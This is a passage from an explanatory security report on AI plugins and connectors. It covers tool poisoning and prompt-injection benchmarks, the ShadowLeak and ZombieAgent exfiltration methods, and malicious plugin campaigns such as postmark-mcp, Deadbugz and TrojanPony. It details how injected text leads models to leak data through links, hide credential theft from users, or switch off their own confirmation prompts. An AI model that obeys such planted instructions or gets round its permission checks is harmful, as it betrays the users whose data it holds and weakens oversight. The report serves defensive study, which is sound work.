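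OpenAI says that it must review and approve any connection beyond the plugin's own server, and that it logs these connections and can revoke them. This limits where the content comes from, but an approved address can still serve new images after the review. The whitepaper describes no specific check on what a widget displays. OpenAI does say in general terms that it may use automated controls to detect plugins that break its policies, and these could cover what the widget displays.

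The moderation that OpenAI does describe for widgets applies to whispers, the messages that a widget sends to the model. OpenAI monitors these in the same way as text from users. This protects the model from the widget, but the abusive review goes from the widget to the user.

OpenAI also relies on rules and review. Plugins must be suitable for users aged 13 to 17 and may not promote goods such as weapons, tobacco or adult content. By default, ChatGPT blocks pages embedded in a widget. A developer can ask for an exception, but OpenAI gives plugins that embed pages extra manual review and often does not approve them for wide distribution. For custom plugins, OpenAI warns administrators that misleading widgets could encourage users to do something unsafe.

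This argument is based on the design of the interface and does not show how often widgets display harmful material. Most developers have commercial reasons to keep abuse off their pages. The gap in moderation matters most for content the developer did not write, such as reviews and uploaded pictures, and for the few developers who mean harm.

### When the plugin passes the question to another model

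Many plugins probably send requests on to a second AI model, judging by PromptArmor's estimate for Claude. The second model's rules may be looser than the platform's on some topics and stricter on others. For example, a hospital's model may discuss drug doses in more detail than a general assistant but refuse to answer anything about politics.

The platform's protections still apply to both the request sent to the plugin and the response it returns. OpenAI says it moderates requests, so a plainly forbidden question may not reach the plugin. The platform's model can also decline to repeat a harmful response. An innocent question that gets a harmful answer is harder to catch, because nothing in the request indicates a problem. If the plugin shows that answer in a widget, the user can see it without the platform's model repeating it.

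OpenAI's 2023 ban on other companies' image models would have prevented part of this in plugins that obeyed it. The current guidelines are less specific. They forbid developers to relay queries to a third party without its authorisation, and they exclude unofficial connectors that only pass requests through. A developer who pays for access to another company's model would normally have that authorisation. The plugin must still follow OpenAI's usage policies, whichever model wrote the answer.

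The evidence on errors is better than the evidence on banned content. In the test by Yang and colleagues, the main models received the second model's summaries without the source text, as they might from a plugin. One summary falsely described the Transformer, the design behind most language models, as using convolution instead of attention. This contradicts the title of the paper that introduced it, *Attention Is All You Need*. The main models repeated such false claims more often about papers published after their training data ended than about older ones.

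In a further test, the main model had to answer questions about long documents from a second model's report, and it adopted the report's false claim in 94.7% of cases. A main model that sees only a report has little chance of catching an error in it. The researchers inserted the errors on purpose, so these rates do not measure how often a real second model would be wrong, or show that the main model would repeat banned material as readily as a false summary.

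### How a plugin differs from the open web

One objection is that a plugin shows little that the open web does not. Anyone with a browser can find false opening times, abusive reviews and models with looser rules. If ChatGPT blocked everything of that kind, a search for restaurants would return very little. Web search also had the highest rate of accepted falsehoods in the main test by Yang and colleagues, which gives the objection some support because the problem is not limited to plugins. The objection is also fairly convincing for a widget that clearly carries the developer's name, as OpenAI requires, because the user is then looking at something close to an ordinary web page.

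The comparison with websites is less convincing when the model rewrites the plugin's response. On a website, the reader can see the site's name, age and general quality. In a chat, a false claim from an unknown server appears in the same style as the rest of the assistant's writing, and the low rate of warnings suggests that the assistant will seldom tell users when a claim is doubtful. Naming the source would restore some of this information, but the user would still have to check it.

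OpenAI has also chosen a standard for plugins that covers users as young as 13, which the open web as a whole does not meet. A parent or school that allows ChatGPT because of that standard has not agreed to everything a search engine could find.

Most visitors to a public web page see much the same content, so somebody may notice a mistake and report it. A plugin server writes each response for one request, so it can give one user the wrong price and everyone else the right one. Websites can personalise their pages too, but a plugin may have no public page to check its responses against.

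Finally, the model may act on what it reads. It may put an odd price from a website straight into its next calculation or request, where a person could stop and think. Yang and colleagues gave six models tasks that required looking up a fact and then calculating with it. The models solved more than 98% of the tasks when the tool results were correct, but only between 20% and 26% when both tools returned false results.

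## Can a plugin's text take control of the model?

If a plugin's response contains an instruction to the model, such as to search the user's email, the model may follow it. This is called prompt injection, and it can let an attacker use the model's permissions to harm the user. In a July 2026 test of 18 models, fewer than 1% of such attacks succeeded against the most resistant model and about half succeeded against the least resistant.

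### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

A language model reads its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text. The sequence includes the provider's rules, the user's message, the tool descriptions and the plugin's responses. Markers show where each part begins and where it came from, and training teaches the model to give some parts more weight than others. But this weighting is only learned, and no separate mechanism stops the model from following an instruction in the wrong part, such as a plugin's response.

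Older software can keep instructions and data apart more strictly. A program that looks up a customer can send the database the search command and the customer's name separately, so that the database never runs the name as a command, whatever it contains. Language models have no such separation, and *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, notes that the protocol doesn't enforce one either. The model has to tell instructions from data by itself, and it can't do so reliably.

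The boundary would be hard to draw anyway, because a plugin needs some influence over the model. A booking tool's description should include instructions on when to call it, and its response may properly include an instruction to ask whether the user wants to sit indoors or outdoors. A model that ignored all such text couldn't use the plugin, so it has to distinguish the instructions that serve the user's request from those that don't.

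### Three sources of hostile text

Suppose a model reads an instruction to copy the user's calendar to an unknown address. It could have got there in three ways:

- Hostile plugin: the developer wrote the instruction.
- Compromised plugin: the developer is honest, but an attacker has broken into the plugin server or altered code that it relies on.
- Honest plugin, stranger's text: the server works correctly and delivers an email, web page or shared document in which somebody else has put the instruction.

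A hostile developer controls their plugin's descriptions, responses and interface, but first has to persuade people to connect it. An attacker who breaks into an honest developer's plugin may gain the same control, and its users already trust it. A stranger who sends an email that a plugin retrieves controls only part of one response, but needs no plugin of their own and no access to anyone's server.

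Reviewing plugins does little against a stranger who plants instructions in the content a plugin retrieves, because the reviewer would find nothing wrong with the plugin. Shen and colleagues describe a case from early 2025 in which someone placed malicious files in public repositories on GitHub, a service where programmers store code. A developer's assistant read one of these files through a GitHub plugin, which worked as its makers intended. The assistant then followed the instructions in the file, using the developer's access rights to take data from private repositories and send it out.

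### Tool descriptions

The platform loads tool descriptions before the user asks for anything, so a malicious description (an attack called tool poisoning) can affect a conversation even if the user never uses the plugin.

In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) measured how often this works. They took 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools and added a poisoned tool to the list that the model received. They gave the model an ordinary request, such as creating a file or sending an email. An attack counted as successful only if the model used one of the server's legitimate tools to carry out the harmful action. The poisoned tool never ran, so a log of the tool calls would list only legitimate tools.

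Across 1,348 test cases and 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average. The success rate was highest for OpenAI's o1-mini, at 72.8%, and lowest for Alibaba's Qwen3-14b with its reasoning mode switched off, at 5.1%.

Attacks that tried to alter one detail of a request, such as the recipient of an email, succeeded in 46.7% of cases. Attacks that tried to make the model take a separate action succeeded less often, in 26.7% or 36.7% of cases depending on what triggered them. Wang and colleagues suggest that a changed detail is harder for a model to notice because the call still matches what the user wanted. A user would probably find it harder to notice too.

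The models almost never refused. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, in less than 3% of cases. When an attack failed, it was usually because the model ignored the poisoned text. In 18.9% of the failures, however, the model tried to run the poisoned tool itself. The researchers did not count this as a success because it would be easier to detect, so the success rates understate how often the text influenced the model.

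More capable models often did worse. For example, switching on Qwen3-8b's reasoning mode raised its rate from 14.0% to 41.8%. Wang and colleagues concluded that models that follow instructions better also follow hostile ones better. That was a reasonable conclusion from the models available in 2025, but newer results show that training can reverse the pattern.

The newer results come from *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026), by two researchers at Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software. In July 2026 they tested 18 models with 45 attack scenarios, most of which used tool descriptions. They ran each model in 12 frameworks, the software developers use to connect models to tools. In MCPTox, a test ended when the model chose its tool call, but here the frameworks carried out the calls. The researchers planted a secret in a file and set up a server to act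 as the attacker's, so they could see what data reached it.

| Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

The average over all 18 models was 22.9%. The three newest Claude models in the test did far better than their predecessors, while Mistral Large 3 did much worse than Mistral Large 2. A newer or larger model is therefore not automatically safer. Shaikh and Montaruli think the amount of safety training is the most likely explanation, but they could not test this directly.

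Refusals have also become more common in some models. Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 of 530 tests, citing the poisoned description. Claude Sonnet 5 made the harmful call only ten times, but in four of those cases it did so after identifying the text as a prompt injection.

An attack counted as successful in this test if the model sent a call aimed at the attacker, whether or not any data arrived. The planted secret verifiably reached the attacker's server in 255 cases, or about 3% of all valid tests. This is probably an underestimate of the danger, because in about half of the successful attacks the model called a dummy tool that could not send anything over the network.

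The frameworks added almost no protection. None of the 12 checked tool descriptions for hostile content, and attacks succeeded at nearly the same rate in nine of them, between 23% and 26%. Shaikh and Montaruli made five disclosures of the problem to four vendors, who rejected all five. These frameworks are mostly for building one's own assistant, so the test doesn't show how ChatGPT or Claude would perform with all their platform protections in place.

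A model's score also depends heavily on how the test is designed. DeepSeek-R1 had one of the worst results in MCPTox, at 70.9%, and one of the best in the newer test, at 3.6%. The two tests used different attacks and different definitions of success, and the version of the model may also have differed. A low score is good evidence of how a model handles the attacks in that test, but weaker evidence of how it handles others.

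Some attacks don't depend much on the wording of a tool's description. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) studies WebMCP, a related system that lets web pages offer tools to an AI agent. It compares GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with three newer models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Two attacks relied simply on getting a malicious tool onto the list, and the newer models called that tool in 94% and 100% of cases, almost as often as the older models did. Of the five kinds of attack that relied on a persuasive description, three were less effective against the newer models and two were about as effective as before. If a malicious tool looks like the right one for the job, a model that reads more carefully may have no reason to avoid it.

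### Instructions for the whole server

In May 2026, ChatGPT began to accept general instructions from plugin servers. These can cover how the model should behave across all of a plugin's tools, whereas a tool description is supposed to cover only one. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* reports that 283 plugins had started to supply such instructions by the end of June. PromptArmor sells monitoring of changes like these.

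Most of these plugins use the field to help the model choose the right tool or call several tools in the right order. The Aleph plugin also uses it to collect feedback, an ordinary purpose that can still create a risk. Its instructions tell the model to submit feedback whenever a tool returns wrong or incomplete results, lacks something the user asked for, or requires an awkward workaround. The model writes the feedback, and a helpful description of the problem could include the figures or names the user was working with. The user may not expect the model to send such a report.

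PromptArmor does not report that Aleph received any sensitive data this way. Nothing about this example is hostile, but a hostile developer could write a similar instruction and call it quality control, and neither the model nor a reviewer could tell the developer's motive from the text. PromptArmor also warns that the field can influence the model outside the plugin's own tasks.

### Responses

Tool responses are the entry point that strangers can reach most easily, and they affect the model differently from tool descriptions. Wang and colleagues took hostile text that an earlier test had placed in tool responses and moved it into tool descriptions. It worked on Qwen3-8b 0.1% of the time, compared with 41.8% for attacks written for descriptions. They suggest that a response is the newest text in the model's context and looks like the next thing to deal with, while a description is background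 that needs a reason to become relevant. A model that resists hostile descriptions may therefore still be vulnerable to hostile responses, and vice versa.

In August 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the provider's rules, but on 3.77% of indirect attacks, which reach the model through material such as emails, files and tool responses. These are OpenAI's own figures, reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

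A month later, OpenAI reported a large improvement. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the model released in September, gives a failure rate of 0.21% on indirect attacks, about one eighteenth of the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI has also retired an older injection test called "Connectors" because recent models had more or less solved it.

Even a 0.21% success rate matters, because an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 3% of the time, and at least one of 100 about 19% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that resists an email once will probably resist a near copy. But an attacker who learns from failures may succeed more often than these estimates.

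The test attacks may also have been relatively easy for the model to recognise, because OpenAI generates them with GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and uses the same approach in training. Gray Swan, an outside firm that develops such tests, provided a useful check by trying 1,810 attacks selected from its public contests. It estimated that an attacker making 15 attempts at a given goal would succeed at least once in 8.5% of cases with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

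Anthropic also reports progress in its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), describing the model as its most robust to date on an external test of indirect prompt injection. The test reflects how Anthropic's products can pass a blocked request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers instead. The older model's resistance therefore matters too, and Opus 4.8 did well in Shaikh and Montaruli's test.

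The setting can affect the risk as much as the model does. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 prompt injection attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended thinking on and no additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Newer models have probably improved on this, but a single figure for prompt injection can still hide large differences between products.

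### How one plugin can affect another

The platform normally puts the descriptions of all connected plugins into the same context, so one plugin's text can change how the model uses another, even if their developers have no connection. In the MCPTox attacks, for example, a description of one tool changed what the model did with a different one.

Iqbal and colleagues had already seen milder versions in their 2023 study of ChatGPT plugins. They drew up a taxonomy that sorts attacks by who acts against whom: plugins and users, plugins and the platform, or plugins and other plugins. Within each pair they listed what an attacker might want, 16 goals in all, and the methods available. Some of the goals belong to users or to the platform, which could for example copy a plugin's data. The goals that concern control of the model are these:

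| What a plugin could do | Plugins capable of it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Change the model's behaviour for a whole session | 6 | AMZPRO made ChatGPT reply only in English |
| Attract requests meant for another plugin or service | 12 | Lexi Shopper received requests that mentioned Amazon |
| Attract all requests on a topic | 14 | Expedia received general travel requests |
| Influence what another plugin receives | 2 | Altered data in a response could become the next plugin's input |

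The AMZPRO plugin helped people write Amazon product listings, and its description included an instruction to reply in English. ChatGPT normally answers in the user's language, but with AMZPRO enabled it answered in English for the rest of the session, even when the user wasn't using the plugin. The developer presumably meant the instruction to apply only to the listings, but the model could not reliably determine this.

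Expedia's plugin description contained an instruction to always use Expedia for any travel question. When Iqbal and colleagues enabled it alongside plugins from Trip.com and Klook, ChatGPT sent their travel questions to Expedia without asking which service they preferred. ChatGPT also sent requests to Lexi Shopper, a plugin that recommends Amazon products, even when the user had asked it not to use a third-party service. The researchers then enabled plugins from Tira, a beauty shop, and Jio, a company that sells from several shops including Tira. When they asked to shop from Tira, ChatGPT sent the request to Jio.

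Commercial self-interest or careless wording would explain all of these cases, and OpenAI's rules now forbid descriptions like Expedia's. But a plainly worded sentence in a plugin's description was enough to override what the user had asked for, without any technical trick. A hostile developer could use the same method to receive requests containing someone else's customer data.

Copied plugins can cause similar confusion. Iqbal and colleagues found two plugins named Upskillr with the same code but different developers. They could not establish whether the apparent copy was malicious, and its server did not respond. A user who installed the wrong one would have sent it everything meant for the original.

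Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Threat Modeling of LLM Applications*, studied custom GPTs, whose builders have much more control over the model than ordinary plugin developers do. They considered cases where the builder, the user or both are malicious, and examined five channels an attack could use: conversation, files, network connections, program commands and sign-in. They identified 26 possible attacks and fully or partly confirmed 19 on the real platform. They left some of the others untested to avoid affecting the platform.

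In one example, a user asks a custom GPT to correct a tax form. The GPT fixes the grammar, changes the user's social security number and secretly sends the form to an outside server. In another, ChatGPT displayed only the domain name of the site a custom GPT was contacting, so a user could trust "github.com" even though the GPT was visiting a page there that an attacker had written.

The figure of 19 out of 26 counts the kinds of attack that were feasible, not the custom GPTs that used them. It also includes attacks by users on builders, such as extracting a GPT's private instructions. And a builder who writes hostile instructions for a custom GPT hasn't really taken control of the model from anyone, because OpenAI gave builders that control, whereas a plugin that does the same in an ordinary chat takes control it was not given.

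### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

A successful prompt injection can be harmless. If a stranger's email makes the model write a poem, it only annoys the user. Serious cases usually require three conditions at once, which the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": the model can read private data, it reads text from untrusted sources, and it can send data out.

This kind of theft requires a model that has access to private data, reads text written by strangers, and can send data out. Removing any one of the three prevents it. Without private data, there is nothing to steal. If the model reads only text the user wrote, a stranger can't give it instructions. If it can't send data out, a stranger can still mislead the user but can't receive the data.

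An email plugin can supply all three by itself, since an inbox contains both private messages and messages from strangers, and the plugin can usually send mail. Separate plugins can also supply one each. For example, a user might connect a document store, a web search tool and a messaging service, each of which looks reasonable on its own. Shen and colleagues include such chains of individually harmless tools in their catalogue. A reviewer who examines one plugin at a time would not see the combination, because the user creates it.

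Data can often leave through features less obvious than a "send" button. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) summarised the first 15 of a series of daily reports by the security researcher Johann Rehberger on ChatGPT, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and other products. Loading a picture from a web address can leak data, because the address itself can contain data and the server hosting the picture records each visit. ChatGPT therefore loaded pictures only from approved domains. But one of those domains belonged to a cloud service where anyone could rent storage and read the visitor logs, so an attacker could still receive data there.

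Willison found that vendors had fixed some of the reported flaws but left others open after 90 or 120 days. Most of the unfixed flaws seemed to be ones where a fix would have made the product much less useful. This loss of usefulness is the main difficulty with the three-part rule, since people connect plugins so that the model can combine private data with outside information and act on the result.

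### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent

Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* describes two attacks on ChatGPT by researchers at the security company Radware. The attacks show how hard it is to stop hostile text from making the model send data out. They used ChatGPT's connections to services such as Gmail. The plugin itself was not malicious, and the hostile text came in an email from an outside attacker.

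The researchers called the first attack ShadowLeak. They sent an email containing instructions that a person would not see but the model would read. When the user later asked ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to work with the inbox, the agent followed the instructions. It collected private data, added it to the address of a link and opened the link, which sent the data to the server at that address. The connection came from OpenAI's computers, so an employer's network monitoring could not have detected it.

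OpenAI responded by letting ChatGPT open links only exactly as it had received them. ChatGPT could no longer add anything to the address, even if instructed to, which blocked the method ShadowLeak had used.

Radware then found a way round the rule, which OpenAI learned of in September 2025 when Radware reported it under the name ZombieAgent. This time the attacker's email supplied a set of finished links, which the model could open without changing them. Each link complied with OpenAI's rule, but the model leaked private data through its choice of links and the order in which it opened them. The user did nothing except ask ChatGPT an ordinary question about their mail. OpenAI fixed this second flaw in mid-December, and Radware published its findings on 8 January 2026.

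OpenAI's first fix restricted the form of a link, but the attacker cared only about what the receiving server could learn. When a model makes a choice based on private data, an outsider who can observe that choice can learn some of the data. A stronger rule would have to consider who receives the connection and what the model has already read, regardless of what the address looks like.

Radware also demonstrated a persistent version of the attack that kept leaking later conversations, and a way for the attack to spread to further targets. These demonstrations by researchers are not evidence that criminals had used either flaw.

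### Which safety systems gave way and which held

These attacks made the model misuse permissions it already had, such as reading mail or opening a link, so the attacker didn't have to switch off the provider's safety systems as a whole. In the ZombieAgent case, the attacker needed neither the user's password nor the access token, because ChatGPT already had permission to read the inbox. Keeping the token out of the model's context still protects against a full takeover of the account, but it doesn't protect the messages.

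Trained behaviour failed most often, since every successful injection in these tests had to get past it. It has also improved the most. But all 18 models in the July test failed at least twice, so even the best training only makes successful attacks rarer, and the provider needs other safeguards for the attempts that get through.

Moderation mainly looks for forbidden content, but the harmful step in an injection is often an ordinary action, such as sending an inoffensive email to the wrong recipient. Wang and colleagues gave this as the reason safety training based on content did so little in their test. Filters can still recognise some attacks. In at least 68 of the tests by Shaikh and Montaruli, a filter on the provider's side stopped Claude Fable 5 before it produced any output. The researchers excluded these tests from the model's success rate, so the 0.4% mainly reflects what the model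 did when the filter let the attack through. VentureBeat reported that, for Claude Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, additional safeguards lowered the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

Confirmation prompts failed in several ways. In the Radware demonstrations, the user saw no prompt, presumably because opening a link did not count as an important action. Claude Code asked for permission before running most commands, but Rehberger found that some of the commands it ran without asking could send data out. He also bypassed GitHub Copilot's prompts by getting it to edit its own settings so that it stopped asking. Both coding products have wider powers than a typical plugin. A prompt helps against an altered recipient only if it displays the recipient and the user reads it.

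The model's own judgement can also determine whether the user is asked for approval. OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra a written policy on when to stop and ask, and tested the policy on workplace tasks designed to invite mistakes. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy reduced the share of tasks with an unintended outcome from 18.8% to 8.0%. With Astra, the share fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, and the rate of data leaks was about the same without the policy (4.3%) as with it (4.5%). Many of these tasks involved ambiguous instructions or confusing permissions, so the figures don't measure prompt injection alone. They suggest that a policy which relies on the model's judgement adds less as the model gets more careful.

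Account enforcement works against a hostile plugin once someone has identified it, because the provider can disable it for everyone. It does little against malicious instructions in a stranger's email. Disabling the Gmail connection would have stopped ZombieAgent, but it would also have taken a useful, legitimate plugin away from all its users.

Limits on network access failed when they were too loose, as with the approved storage domain and the rule on links. In the July test, however, one limit held by accident. AG2, one of the 12 frameworks, rarely completed the outgoing calls specified in the poisoned descriptions because of how its developers had built it. The models were as susceptible as in the other frameworks and still produced the malicious calls. Only 4.6% of the attacks on AG2 counted as successful, mostly because the model had read the planted file, and no data reached the attacker's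 server in any of its 810 tests.

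## What have malicious plugins done in practice?

Most known malicious plugins have copied emails or installed software that steals passwords. Their targets were mainly programmers, who got them from public code sites and open marketplaces. As of early December 2026, no published report documents a malicious plugin in the reviewed directories of ChatGPT or Claude. Browser extensions have exposed the AI conversations of far more people, but they aren't plugins, and AI platforms don't control them.

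### An email plugin that copied every message

Postmark is a service that companies use to send emails such as invoices and password resets. In September 2025 a developer copied the code of Postmark's own plugin and published it as postmark-mcp on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. The copy ran on users' own computers, not on the developer's server. Postmark later said that it had no connection with the package and that its own service was unaffected, as Paubox reported.

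The first 15 versions worked as promised. Version 1.0.16 had one extra line of code, which blind-copied every email to the developer's address. Koi Security, which sells monitoring of software packages, discovered the line. It published its findings on 25 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*. *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in the public database OSV, confirms that the package turned malicious in that version.

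The developer uploaded the package on 15 September, according to The Hacker News (2025), and ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the malicious version to 17 September. Koi writes that developers had come to rely on the package every day before it changed, but they had only about two days to do so. The malicious version was then available for about eight days before Koi's report.

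The package had 1,643 downloads in total. Koi guessed that about 300 organisations were sending 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day, based on its reported figure of 1,500 downloads a week and an assumption that 20% of these were in active use. If only 2% were in use, the estimate would be 30 organisations. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him, but installed copies stayed on people's computers and could keep copying their emails.

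The model wrote an ordinary request to send an email to the right person, and the package added the extra recipient afterwards, so the attack worked without deceiving the model. A confirmation prompt showing the model's request would have displayed the correct address.

### A server that changed its text after three calls

On 10 August 2026, one GitHub account proposed changes to 23 AI and software projects within 74 minutes. Most of the changes would have added a plugin called productivity-suite to a project's settings, so that people using the project might connect to the plugin without choosing to. Pillar Security, which sells AI security products, published these findings two days later in *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026).

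The plugin offered two tools, one to format text and one to summarise it. Its server counted the calls from each connected assistant and, after three calls, began sending different tool descriptions. The new descriptions contained instructions for the model to look for passwords and access keys on the user's computer and to hide this from the user. Pillar's researchers confirmed the change by sending the server only harmless text.

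The campaign seems to have failed. When Pillar checked, no project had merged the changes through GitHub's usual process; 19 proposals were closed and four were still open. Fogel names no victims and doesn't report that any model obeyed the instructions. But somebody could have connected to the server another way, and it was still running when Pillar published its warning.

Deadbugz was a rug pull from the user's point of view, although the hostile text had been in the server's code all along. The code was public, so a reviewer could have found the text by reading it, but not by trying each tool once. Outside reviewers can't read the code of most hosted plugins, so they can only try the tools.

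PolicyLayer's *MCP rug pull* reported in April 2026 finding no named victim of an attack that changed tool descriptions after approval. PolicyLayer sells controls against such attacks, so it had little reason to understate the threat. Deadbugz shows that someone has since tried the method outside a laboratory, but it adds no known victim.

### Fake plugins for Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, can load skills and plugins shared on GitHub. In late July 2026 an attacker published "improved" versions of several popular ones. These copies kept the original functions but also contained a hidden Windows program. Some ran it during installation, and another ran it whenever the model called the tool.

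The program installed MopsStealer, a trojan that weakened the computer's antivirus protection, restarted itself after every reboot and downloaded more software to steal passwords. The security company AIR documented the campaign on 26 November and named it TrojanPony, according to Infobae's *Alertan sobre plugins falsos de Claude Code que esconden troyanos* (2026).

The fakes looked popular as well as useful. Five of them appeared in GitHub's list of trending projects with a total of 2,482 stars, most of which AIR believes the attacker bought. Clubic's *De faux plugins pour Claude Code volent des mots de passe* adds that one copy had passed automated security scans by Gen Agent Trust Hub, Socket and Snyk. That copy was listed with those results on skills.sh, a public directory run by the software company Vercel, and was still there on 29 November.

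The attacker had hidden the malicious code in a library file next to a genuine, signed program, which may have helped it get past the scanners. But researchers at the security company Trail of Bits had already got round all three scanners in June with simple techniques.

AIR counted 487 malicious GitHub repositories, 413 of them copies of the fake tools and skills. It did not count infected computers. The wider campaign harmed at least a few people, because the attacker used an access token stolen from a developer and 20 of the repositories had links to compromised developer accounts. The attacker's original account has disappeared, but the 413 copies were still online when AIR investigated, about four months after the first fakes appeared.

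### Other attacks through open marketplaces

TrojanPony was one of several campaigns in places where almost anyone can publish. ClawHub is a marketplace of skills for OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own computers. In early 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there. In February, The Hacker News (2026) reported that Koi had found 341 malicious skills among 2,857. Of these, 335 told users to install a password stealer for Macs, which they presented as a prerequisite.

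ClawHub then added automated screening. Between February and May, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, still found five malicious skills that the screening had not blocked. One contained an artificially large file, which exceeded the scanners' size limits. After Unit 42 reported the skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts.

Other attackers on skills.sh copied existing skills under similar names, waited for people to install the copies, and then added instructions for the AI agent to collect passwords and access keys and send them out. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that Zenity Labs, which discovered the campaign, counted more than 1.7 million installs of one family of skills. Zenity counted installs rather than people, and could not determine how many users lost data. Vercel and Microsoft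 removed the skills that Zenity identified, but users had to delete installed copies themselves.

Like Deadbugz, this attack depended on the model obeying hostile text. It may have had a better chance of working because the user had chosen to install the skill, and a model has less reason to distrust such a skill than an instruction in a stranger's email.

AI assistants can also direct users to malicious plugins. In a campaign called FakeGit, more than 800 of about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories posed as skills or MCP servers, according to Forkast. The security company Island found in tests that Claude Code, Gemini and ChatGPT could all suggest the malicious repositories to a user who had not supplied a link. The assistant then passed on the attacker's installation instructions as if they were ordinary documentation.

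Sometimes the user never chooses the plugin. Raj (2026), in *SANDWORM_MODE*, describes malicious npm packages from February 2026 with names similar to those of popular ones. Besides stealing passwords, they installed a malicious MCP server on the programmer's computer and connected it to coding assistants such as Cursor. The attacker's code was already running on the machine when it installed the plugin, so the plugin did not cause the break-in.

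### The ChatGPT and Claude directories

The lack of documented cases in the reviewed directories is mildly reassuring. Criminals who want passwords may prefer GitHub because it is easier to publish hundreds of copies there and buy stars for them than to get through the kind of check that directories require.

But researchers would also find it harder to discover a malicious directory plugin. Koi could examine postmark-mcp because npm packages are public, whereas a hosted plugin's code stays on its developer's server.

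Plugins in a directory can also have had different levels of review. Anthropic's *Connector verification* distinguishes "Verified" plugins, which Anthropic has reviewed for quality and security, from "Community" plugins, which have passed automated checks but not an in-depth review. A malicious Community plugin would therefore be weaker evidence of a failure by Anthropic's human reviewers than a malicious Verified one.

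The closest documented case on a provider's own site involved custom GPTs. In September 2026, researchers at the security company Huntress found one named "Plus 5.6", which looked like an official OpenAI model and had a genuine ChatGPT web address. Some victims reached it through a sponsored Google result for "ChatGPT". It replied to every message that ChatGPT was having problems and gave a link to a "backup domain". That page told victims to run a command that installed software giving an attacker control of their computer.

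*A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Huntress investigated at least 40 incidents connected with that outside page, but could confirm only two infections that began with the custom GPT. OpenAI reportedly removed one GPT on 25 September, but this didn't stop the attacker from publishing more, and researchers found another from the same campaign two days later.

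Official plugins can also be dangerous, even when nobody means harm. Koi Security found serious flaws in three extensions that Anthropic itself had written for Claude's desktop program. The extensions had more than 350,000 downloads, and a malicious website could have used the flaws to run commands on a user's computer. The flaws were programming mistakes, but they could have done the same damage as a malicious plugin.

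### Browser extensions that copy AI chats

A browser extension can read a conversation without connecting to the AI platform. If the user has allowed it to read web pages, it can copy what they type and the assistant's answers from the page. The provider's confirmation prompts and network limits don't apply, because the extension runs in the user's browser. Google or Microsoft can remove it from their extension stores, but OpenAI and Anthropic can't.

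The largest case is Urban VPN Proxy, a free privacy tool with over 6 million users on Chrome alone. On 9 July 2025 its publisher released an update that copied users' conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other assistants. Browsers install such updates automatically. Koi Security discovered the copying and found the same code in seven more of the publisher's Chrome and Edge listings, which brought the total to over 8 million users. The copying was still going on when Koi published its findings in late 2025.

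The copying continued when users switched off the VPN or the advertised "AI protection", and they could stop it only by removing the extension. The publisher mentioned in its privacy policy that it collected AI prompts and answers and disclosed prompts for "marketing analytics purposes", but declared in the Chrome store listing that it did not sell user data to third parties outside approved uses. People who had installed the extension before the update never saw the revised consent notice.

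Urban VPN Proxy had a "Featured" badge, which Google awards only after a review. Koi argues that the reviewers either missed the copying or accepted it. Google may instead have awarded the badge before the update that added the copying.

Two other Chrome extensions, with 600,000 and 300,000 users, imitated a legitimate AI sidebar made by the company AITOPIA. OX Security's *900K Users Compromised* reports that they sent users' ChatGPT and DeepSeek conversations and the addresses of all open tabs to an outside server every 30 minutes. The extensions had asked permission to collect "anonymous, non-identifiable analytics data", which did not describe the conversations and addresses they took.

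OX reported the extensions to Google on 29 December 2025. Google later withdrew the larger one's "Featured" badge, but both extensions were still available when The Hacker News covered the case. OX doesn't say when the copying began, so its duration is unknown.

The Hacker News also reported that Similarweb's extension, with 1 million users, had been able to monitor AI conversations since May 2025. Similarweb, an established company that measures web traffic, made the collection explicit in its privacy policy and a pop-up notice around the end of that year. Users may not have understood what they agreed to, but this differs from hiding the collection behind a false description. In March 2026, DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* (2026) described a clearer case of deception, in which a supposed ad blocker for ChatGPT sent copies of the conversation page to a private Discord channel.

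### How the cases compare

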